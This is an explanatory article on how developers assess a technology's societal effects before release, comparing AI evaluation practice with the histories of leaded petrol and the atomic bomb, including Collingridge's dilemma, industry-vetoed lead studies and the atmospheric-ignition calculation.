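# How AI developers assess effects on society before release, and earlier technologies that were built first

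## Assessing a technology's effects on society before its release

A pre-release assessment is a developer's study of what a technology will probably do to people and institutions, made before anyone outside the developer's organisation can use it. These effects, usually called societal effects, include changes to jobs, mental health, elections, rights and public safety. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish some work of this kind when they release a major model, and several have signed public pledges about it. The makers of earlier technologies, including leaded petrol, the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and Facebook, also had to decide, or let others decide, how much to find out about the effects beforehand.

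Release means making a product or model available outside the organisation that built it, whether to everyone or to a limited group. A builder can study the consequences at three moments:

- **Before building**, only a plan exists, so the study consists of reasoning, analogy and forecasts. Giving up the plan is still cheap.
- **Before release**, there is a finished thing to measure, though nobody yet lives with it. By now the builder has spent the money and has often announced a date.
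- **After release**, the evidence is far better, because real people are using the product, and changing course is far harder.

Some developers use a staged release to test a system while people are using it. They start by releasing weaker versions or giving fewer people access, and watch the effects before going further.

The AI models behind chatbots are very large sets of adjustable numbers. In training, computers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Further training on worked examples and people's ratings shapes how it answers. The developer then tests the model with fixed sets of scored questions and with red-teaming, in which people try to make it do harm in order to find its weaknesses. The developer may release the model through an app, through a paid connection that other companies build on, or as a file that anyone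 can download and nobody can later recall. The release often comes with a system card, which reports tests, known risks and safeguards. Testing by the developer is called first-party evaluation, and testing by someone independent is called third-party evaluation. Developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence when they are made, may also have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a test shows danger.

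### Testing a model and studying its users

A chatbot can affect society by leaking private data or by putting people out of work, but assessing these two effects requires quite different evidence. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) bases its framework on that difference. It defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any length of time, with a focus on active, measurable harm, and sorts evaluations into two levels.

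| | Technical base system | People and society |
|---|---|---|
| What an evaluator examines | A model or its components, with no set use | What happens between the system and the people around it |
| Categories | Bias and stereotypes; cultural values and sensitive content; unequal performance across groups; privacy; financial costs; environmental costs; the labour of data workers and moderators | Trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; ecosystem and environment |
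| Example | Does the model reveal private data from its training text? | Do unemployment and pay change? |

An evaluator can test for data leakage before a model has any customers, because leakage is a property of the model itself. Models memorise pieces of their training text, which can include phone numbers, addresses and medical records, and an evaluator can prompt a model repeatedly to see how much of that material it reproduces. Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless call the discovery of memorisation a hard problem, and the same prompts may work better or worse after a developer updates the model.

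Effects on employment are hard to measure before release. A researcher can give a group of workers a language model for a set task and measure what they earn per minute, a figure that reflects both speed and quality. This is useful, but it tests the model's effect on a task rather than on a labour market. Solaiman and colleagues suggest longer-run variables, including unemployment rates, salaries for a given skill and the overall cost of services, all of which depend on what many firms decide to do with the product. They concede that few general methods exist for assessing effects on this scale, since an evaluator must first imagine what people will use the system for.

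Google DeepMind's framework, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), has a separate layer for effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. One of its examples is cheating on school assignments. To study that, an evaluator has to learn who uses the system, in what circumstances, and which of those uses other people regard as cheating, because inspecting the model alone would not reveal this.

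The levels inform each other. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which covers 186 release reports, treats tests of the base model as a way to flag potential harms and societal studies as a way to see how those harms show up. An evaluator can measure a skewed association in a model's output before release, but has to study the model in use to link that association to systemic discrimination. So readers can learn very little about a model's effects on jobs or elections from even a long and honest table of test results.

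### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, when it is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he writes in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

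The early ignorance is only partly due to a lack of effort. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects appear only as firms build it into products and sell them widely, and as people change their behaviour in response. By then, some groups have an interest in keeping the technology. The problem is worse because benefits tend to be concrete and immediate, and particular people can capture them, while harms tend to arrive late and be spread thinly across everyone.

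Taken literally, the dilemma would make control of technology impossible, yet societies have controlled technologies in the past. Parson's explanation is that the dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. New machines often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what combustion emits. With nuclear power and aviation, engineers cannot trace every path to an accident in advance, but they can build redundant safeguards into systems that technically competent organisations run. The dilemma is most severe where harm depends on how people respond. This happens to a small degree even with fuel-saving cars, whose owners drive more and cancel up to a third of the saving. People's responses matter much more with smartphones and social media, which have many uses. Parson also lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that regulators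 may target the wrong thing. If Parson is right, the dilemma is most severe for the effects of AI that testing a model cannot reveal.

Collingridge's answer to this problem was to make decisions that are cheap to reverse. He did not think better forecasting would solve it. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle.

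Collingridge also offered an explanation of why builders fail to change course even when they could. Competition can lead rivals to work only on improving the same design, and experts who work for large organisations tend to be optimistic about those organisations' projects. Genus and Stirling argue that although Collingridge wanted affected people to have a say, he never explained how to identify them in advance or how they would gain any influence against stronger interests.

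### Precaution and learning by use

One response to the dilemma is to put the burden of proof on the builder. In its strictest form, nobody may introduce a technology until its developer has shown that it will do no harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development takes a milder position, that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Supporters of either version argue partly from fairness, because the builder usually knows most about the product and stands to gain most from it, while the people who bear the risk may never have agreed to it. They also argue that some damage is permanent, so waiting for proof of harm may mean acting too late.

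Parson similarly argues that if waiting for better knowledge means suffering serious harm in the meantime, governments will have to act without it, perhaps by intervening early in a technology's development, restricting some research or barring particular uses in advance. They would have to loosen or tighten the rules as evidence came in. He acknowledges that officials with technical expertise would gain power at the expense of democratic processes, that companies would need some way to appeal, and that the United States would be giving up its presumption that research and new products may go ahead unless there is a compelling reason to stop them.

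The opposing view is that study on paper cannot supply the missing knowledge. If a technology's effects appear only in use, a builder who waits for proof that it is harmless will never release it, and the public will never get its benefits. People who run complex systems learn to understand large failures through operating experience, including experience of small failures. Collingridge partly agreed, since he believed in trial and error as long as the trials were small and the errors did little harm.

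Delaying a technology can cause deaths as well as financial losses. Parson cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, while the projected toll of cancers from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor disaster is about 4,000 in total. He uses the comparison to defend nuclear power's safety record, but it also shows that refusing a frightening new technology can mean keeping a familiar one that kills more people.

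Much of the disagreement is about whether a mistake can be reversed. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later, which Parson counts as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime. Learning by use also requires someone to study the effects, which its enthusiasts sometimes overlook. A company that releases a product without collecting data on its users' health or work learns nothing from exposing them to it, and a company that does collect the data still needs a reason to act on it.

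### Two American attempts to assess first

The US National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before they take a major action that would significantly affect the human environment, such as approving a railway. The statement sets out the action's likely effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources that would be permanently used up.

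After this review, the agency may still choose the more harmful option. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" decisions, and it reaffirmed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). That case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin in Utah. The board reviewing the railway held six public meetings, gathered more than 1,900 comments and wrote over 3,600 pages before approving it. Opponents sued, and an appeals court overturned the approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling at one end of the route and the extra refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even when those effects are foreseeable. This is a serious limit on the law as a model for assessing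 general-purpose technologies, because most of their effects on society depend on other people's later decisions.

The majority also strongly criticized delay, writing that fear of lawsuits led agencies to write ever longer statements and that opponents used the law to slow down projects of all kinds, including wind and solar farms. Three of the eight justices who took part agreed with the outcome but not with this reasoning. Congress had already limited statements in 2023, normally to 150 pages and two years of preparation. Parson complains instead that assessments meant to inform decisions in advance have often decayed into procedure, though the Court would answer that the statute only ever required procedure.

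Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Legislators were to weigh its findings when they considered bills, but the office had no power to stop anyone from building or selling anything.

It was also never quite clear whom the office's warnings were for. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* says that its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted the office to set its own agenda and listed priorities that included technology's effects on productivity, inflation and employment. That was close to the founding idea of early warning, but it fit poorly with the office's other job of serving congressional committees.

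Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, took on some of the work in 2002. Sargent (2020) counts 16 technology assessments there up to 2019, fewer than one a year. The auditor then set up a dedicated office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. Attempts to revive the original office continue. In October 2026, U.S. Representative Don Beyer (2026) and colleagues from both parties announced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, which Will (2026) describes as meant to help lawmakers confront AI.

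### Questions for each case

A private company does not have to prepare an environmental impact statement if its product needs no federal money or permit, and an adviser to Congress cannot block the product's release. The amount of assessment has therefore depended heavily on the builders and the pressures on them. The same questions apply to leaded petrol in the 1920s and to an AI model in 2026: what anyone could have foreseen from the evidence available at the time, who did foresee it and whether they were inside the organisation, who had the power to stop the release, and what pushed the builders to proceed.

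## Leaded petrol, 1921–1926: sold first, studied after workers died

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid lead compound that dissolves in petrol. On 9 December 1921, researchers at the General Motors laboratories in Dayton, Ohio, found that a very small dose of it stops knock, the rattle an engine makes when its fuel burns too fast. Knock limited engine design. An engine gets more work from each gallon if the piston compresses the air and fuel harder before the spark, but with the petrol then on sale, harder compression caused knock.

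Charles Kettering, who ran the company's research, described the search in a speech printed in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Iodine worked, but nobody could get enough of it. His team tried aniline, selenium and tellurium, then worked systematically through the elements and came to lead "almost as a last resort". Lead was forty or fifty times as effective as anything they had tried before. The burnt lead fouled the spark plugs, so the engineers added a bromine compound that carried the lead out of the motor with the exhaust.

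### Lead or alcohol

Ethanol (ordinary alcohol) also stops knock when it makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel. *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) shows from company papers that the General Motors researchers knew this. Thomas Midgley, who led the fuel work, wrote in 1922 that engineers had known for some time about the effect of alcohol and benzene on knock. In a memo to Kettering that year, he called alcohol "of course, the fuel of the future". About two dozen other industrial countries already used it in motor fuel.

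Lead had a commercial advantage over alcohol. General Motors held the patent on using tetraethyl lead in fuel and could take a share of every treated gallon, whereas any rival could blend alcohol. Lead was also cheap, at about a penny a gallon. In March 1923 Midgley estimated that the additive could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

Kovarik's evidence that alternatives existed is convincing, but it is less clear that alcohol could have replaced lead everywhere. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, so a nationwide 10 per cent blend would have needed 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol a year. In 1920 Midgley had sent an assistant to Yale to study how to make alcohol from plant waste, but called him back when the work looked likely to take many months.

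### Warnings before the first sale

Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison. In 1922, General Motors asked Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on war gases, and several other outside scientists to investigate the new lead additive. Henderson later said that he had been willing, as long as the company did not dictate the work, and that he believed the others had been too. He said the company then dropped the matter.

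Government scientists were worried too, according to letters that the historians Rosner and Markowitz found in the National Archives (*A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the assistant surgeon general of "a serious menace to the public health", and predicted that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He advised relying on the industry for data.

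In December, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that part-owned General Motors, whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that the companies had given the question very serious thought, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. When leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, the makers' assessment was a prediction without measurements. Cumming could not demand measurements because no federal law gave his service power over such a product, and the service had no money for a study of its own.

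### A study the makers could veto

In September 1923, seven months after sales began, General Motors agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from engines burning leaded petrol. The bureau would provide the laboratory and lend the study the government's authority. At the company's request, the bureau agreed not to give the press progress reports, and its staff avoided the word "lead" even in letters to one another, in case the letters leaked.

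From June 1924, the bureau had to send its manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism". In August, the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just set up to sell the additive, asked to add the word "approval", and the bureau agreed. In July, a General Motors research director had already told the American Medical Association that the study would find no danger from exhaust.

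The animals may well have stayed healthy, but because of the veto, readers had no way to know whether the bureau could have published the opposite result. The study's design was also weak. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and one of the country's leading authorities on lead poisoning, pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. Clark had warned about that dust two years earlier.

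### Deaths at Bayway

Five of the 49 workers in the tetraethyl lead plant at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died between 26 and 30 October 1924. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. DuPont engineers had visited Bayway that September and judged its precautions "grossly inadequate". Several men had already died at the General Motors works in Dayton and at a DuPont plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, but nobody outside the companies had connected those deaths.

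Midgley told reporters that the workers had been careless, and washed his hands in the fluid to show that brief contact was harmless. The year before, he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. Several places banned leaded petrol, including Philadelphia, New Jersey and New York City, where the ban lasted more than three years.

The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth death, and called the danger of lead accumulating in the streets "seemingly remote". Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the bureau that its report was inadequate. In an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Emery Hayhurst soon vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol for the public. Hayhurst was an Ohio health official who sat on the journal's editorial committee and was also a paid consultant to Ethyl.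 In 1985 the journal published what amounted to an apology, as Rosner (2026) recalls in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us*.

The deaths forced officials to consider whether leaded petrol was safe for the public, but could not show whether it was. The Bayway workers had breathed and touched the concentrated compound, while drivers and pedestrians would be exposed to it for the rest of their lives after it had been diluted more than a thousandfold and burnt.

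### The conference of May 1925

*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reports that Ethyl stopped sales on 5 May 1925, after distributing about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. On 20 May, Cumming held a one-day meeting in Washington with the makers, their critics and state health officials.

The makers argued that the country needed the additive. Many people expected American oil to run out, and Kettering said that engines designed for the new fuel could be at least 50 per cent more efficient. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and said that fear without proof was not a good enough reason to stop it. The fuel had been on sale for 27 months without a confirmed case of poisoning from ordinary use. Health inspectors in Cincinnati had questioned workers at every filling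 station and found no illness that anyone attributed to the fuel. The makers disagreed more about the factory deaths than their press statements suggested. Midgley again stressed discipline, while DuPont's general manager admitted that mistakes in plant design had led to deaths.

Henderson replied that lead accumulates in the body. A house painter might be excreting lead only as fast as he absorbed it at work, he said, so a little more from the street could make him ill. He also cited two results that were awkward for the makers, who had funded the research. The dust in the Bureau of Mines' exhaust chamber was 10 per cent lead, and Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist working for the industry, had found lead in control animals that were supposed to be unexposed. Hamilton said a company might manage the risk inside its own factory, but she doubted that anyone could do so for the whole country.

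During a break she told Kettering that there were thousands of better things to put in petrol. According to a colleague of his who was present, he offered her twice her salary to name one. The conference never examined the alternatives, so the delegates compared lead with having no improved fuel, rather than with alcohol. The *New York World* reported that the organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope.

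Most of the health officials thought it unfair to ban the product without definite evidence of harm, but wanted more research. The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts to report by 1 January if possible, and asked that leaded petrol stay off the market until then.

### The study of 252 men

The committee had seven members, mostly university scientists. It started work in June 1925 and relied on examinations of 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers in Dayton and Cincinnati.

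| Men examined | Exposure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers employed by the City of Dayton | Petrol without lead | 36 |
| Drivers | Leaded petrol, over two years | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | Petrol without lead | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | Leaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers in two industrial plants | Serious exposure to lead dust | 61 |

The doctors saw some damage to red blood cells and slight storage of lead, but no outward signs of poisoning such as weak muscles or discoloured gums. One member roughly estimated exposure in the street from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Independent researchers who sampled city air in the 1960s found far more lead than he had estimated.

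On 17 January 1926, the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations governed its sale and use. The committee wrote that it had examined few people over a short period because it had little time. It warned that wider use might create different conditions, and that small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause poisoning or chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". It urged Cumming to continue the investigation and to ask Congress to fund it. Committee member C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale also recommended an intensive search for less poisonous additives. Neither the public study nor the search took place, and leaded petrol went back on sale.

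Even a careful version of this study would have missed the worst effect, which was the harm to children's intelligence. The committee examined no children, whose developing brains are more vulnerable to lead. It also looked for visible illness, which in children typically appears at about 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. At lower levels a child seems well but scores a few points lower on an intelligence test, a difference no doctor can detect in one child. To reliably detect a gap of three IQ points between two groups, a researcher needs about 400 children in each, more than the committee's whole sample. The men had also been exposed to very little leaded petrol, since the 300 million gallons used in 27 months were only about a fortieth of the petrol Americans burned in 1925 alone.

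Nobody in 1926 could have run the tests that later revealed this harm. But the committee had described what evidence it lacked, and a longer study under public control might have begun to collect it.

### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe took over the research instead, and the industry paid for it. In 1928 he explained that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, it seemed best not to repeat such extensive studies with public money. He was a professor at the University of Cincinnati, director of a laboratory named after Kettering, and Ethyl's medical director, all at the same time. For about forty years he and his associates produced nearly all the research on the question.

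Under Kehoe's rule, named after the man who defended it, a product stays in use until its critics prove that it does harm. Like any policy of learning by use, the rule depends on competent, independent people continuing to look for harm.

A study that finds no harm is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found the harm if it existed. Otherwise, missing evidence starts to count as evidence of safety. Suppose a test always clears a safe product but also clears a dangerous one nine times out of ten. A clean result should raise the odds that the product is safe by only about a ninth, and repeating the study with the same blind spot adds almost nothing. Kehoe nevertheless treated decades of such results as a settled answer. Some thirty years after the controversy, Kehoe observed in *Tetraethyl Lead* that few people still seemed concerned about the hazard.

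Kehoe also taught that lead in the body was natural, and harmless to adults below 80 micrograms per decilitre. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, undermined the first claim while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples, and he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural background. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Henderson had noticed the same problem on a smaller scale in Kehoe's control animals forty years earlier.

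The industry's long hold on the subject still affected regulators in 1972, when the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limits on lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support the limits in public. It helped the regulators that new cars required unleaded fuel, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that General Motors favoured for meeting new pollution standards. Ethyl sued over the limits and lost in 1976, when an appeals court held that the law did not require proof of actual harm. Under Kehoe's rule, the regulators would have had to wait until 1979, when a study that measured lead in schoolchildren's teeth provided the first convincing evidence that low exposure reduces children's IQ.

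### The cost

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated how much lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015. They used blood samples that a national health survey had taken from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For earlier years, back to 1940, they had no such survey, so they estimated blood lead from leaded petrol consumption, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted people into seven bands of childhood exposure, applied to each band an IQ loss derived from earlier studies of children in several countries, and added up the results.

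McFarland and colleagues estimated a total loss of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points. The figures for people born before 1976 depend on predicted exposure. Blood tests also cannot distinguish lead in petrol from lead in paint or old pipes, so the total includes harm from sources other than petrol. The paper identifies leaded petrol as the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. Consistent with this, average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, as leaded petrol was phased out.

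In 2002, drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol. The last filling stations to sell it for cars, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale (UN Environment Programme, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021).

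## The atomic bomb, 1942–1945: physical risk calculated, social effects raised late

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves ran it for the Army. The physicist Arthur Compton directed its laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the one at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bomb. The project exploded its first device in the desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Three weeks later the Army bombed Hiroshima. A weapon's first use is the closest equivalent to a release.

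The makers of leaded petrol had relied on a prediction without measurements. The bomb's builders did much better on one question of public safety. Three years before the Trinity test, they had worked out a first answer to whether the explosion could set fire to the air. They had no comparable procedure for assessing how the bomb would affect relations between countries, and the people who raised that question had no power over the decision.

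### Could an explosion ignite the air?

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, can also release energy. But nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speeds, which requires very high temperatures.

In July 1942 Oppenheimer and a small group of theorists met at Berkeley, California. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He asked whether such a bomb might also ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can react to form carbon and oxygen, releasing a lot of energy. If that energy set off further reactions, the burning might spread through the whole atmosphere.

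Bethe described what happened next in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell Compton, his superior. Bethe worked on the problem, found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced the others. Later, at Los Alamos, Teller had Konopinski do a more thorough calculation.

The argument compares how fast a patch of very hot air gains and loses energy, because a reaction can spread only if each newly heated patch gains energy faster than it loses it. The patch gains energy from fusion, at a rate per nucleus proportional to n⟨σv⟩Q. In this expression, n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ is the effective target area one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which they approach, and Q is the energy from each reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions.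 The patch loses energy through its electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes and takes the heat with it because air is very transparent to it.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in Los Alamos report LA-602. The report is dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, so it may not match the wartime reasoning in every detail. Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so they chose values that would overstate the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

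The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and near 100 billion degrees, losses exceeded gains by less than three to one. But the heated region also had to be large enough to keep the reaction's energy inside it. To heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, a bomb would have to burn about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material completely. The Trinity device contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, the escaping radiation would also draw extra energy from the electrons, which would increase the losses further.

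Bethe (1946) explained to the public that the margin of safety was vast at temperatures a bomb could actually produce. He was writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal Chicago scientists had founded after the war. He estimated that the air around a bomb reached roughly a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. He calculated that even at the star's temperature, the most likely reactions in water would fall short of replacing the lost heat by a factor of at least 10²⁶. Stars keep burning because their radiation escapes so slowly, whereas a small fireball cools almost at once.

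Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not rule out that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of good experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

### Three in a million

According to a popular story, Compton agreed to continue work on the bomb only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below a fixed limit. The story comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the limit as three in a million. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million, about one-ninth of the Nautilus figure.

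Bethe rejected the whole story. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived it in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He later told Horgan that Compton kept worrying because he had never seen the calculations. Bethe was defending his own work, but the energy comparison produces a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability, and it is hard to see what calculation could have yielded either figure. Buck's article is therefore weak evidence that the project ever agreed on an acceptable chance of ending the world.

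A risk estimate would also have to allow for mistakes by the physicists. The total risk is the chance that the calculation is sound times the risk it implies, plus the chance that it is flawed times the risk in that case. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and the risk given an error is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of error. Teller seems to have been thinking along these lines in October 1945, when he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations.

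American weapon designers made an error of this kind nine years later. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT, but the yield was 15 megatons. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would absorb neutrons and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium, but they treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as nearly inert. A fast neutron can break lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, so most of the lithium-7 also made fuel. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

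The designers of Castle Bravo based their best estimate on an incomplete list of reactions. The atmospheric calculation instead set a pessimistic bound by assuming that practically every nitrogen collision would cause a reaction, so an overlooked reaction was less likely to invalidate it. The bound still depended on the physicists having understood how the energy escapes.

### Bohr's attempt to start talks in 1944

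The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned about the project after reaching England. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that when Bohr went on to Los Alamos, his first serious question about the bomb was "Is it really big enough?" Bohr apparently meant big enough to change how nations dealt with one another.

Bohr expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down in peacetime and an arms race to follow. In a memorandum to President Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, which *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes at length, he argued that any temporary advantage from the bomb might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". The project had proved smaller than anyone might have expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the materials, so other countries would build a bomb too.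 To prevent a secret competition, governments would have to open their industries and military preparations to one another, which none would do without a guarantee of common security. Bohr therefore wanted the Americans and British to approach the Soviet government before the bomb was finished. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that a later offer might look like coercion.

Bohr did reach the two people who could have acted on this. He met Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May 1944, but could hardly speak because Churchill spent the meeting bickering with his own scientific adviser. In August, Roosevelt had a long and encouraging conversation with him. But in September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a note rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb. In the note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's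 *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Oppenheimer thought Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr. Bohr had wanted to talk privately with Stalin's government first, and to have a public announcement only if that went well. His efforts immediately led to the loss of his access to Roosevelt, and he never managed to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have responded. Bohr knew how secretive the Soviet state was, and it would have had to give up a great deal to become open. But Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so Roosevelt and Churchill were protecting less of a secret than they believed.

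Stimson reached part of the same conclusion. In his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), he warned Harry Truman on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after Truman became president, that it was "practically certain" the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely. With Truman's approval, and less than three months before the first test, he then set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientific administrators. Its task was to recommend how to use atomic weapons in wartime and to develop a position for the period after the war (OSTI, *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*).

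### The Franck Report and the panel's answer

On 1 June the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning. Compton briefed his Chicago staff the next day, and a flurry of activity followed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Nazi Germany, chaired a committee with Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. They finished their report on 11 June.

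*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) based its argument on the fact that the American lead would not last. Physicists everywhere knew the basic science, and Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. American industry could make more and bigger bombs than anyone else, but that would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, and a rival that feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first.

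Franck and colleagues expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Other parts of the forecast have held up less well. They thought the race was likely to lead to war, and that without an international agreement the only real protection was to scatter American cities and factories. The United States never scattered them, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

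The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard to persuade the world to trust American promises to abolish such weapons. After a demonstration, the United States could still use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If international control was hopeless, the report argued, the government should not even demonstrate the bomb yet, because every month of delay would lengthen the American lead. It admitted that the public might then not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen.

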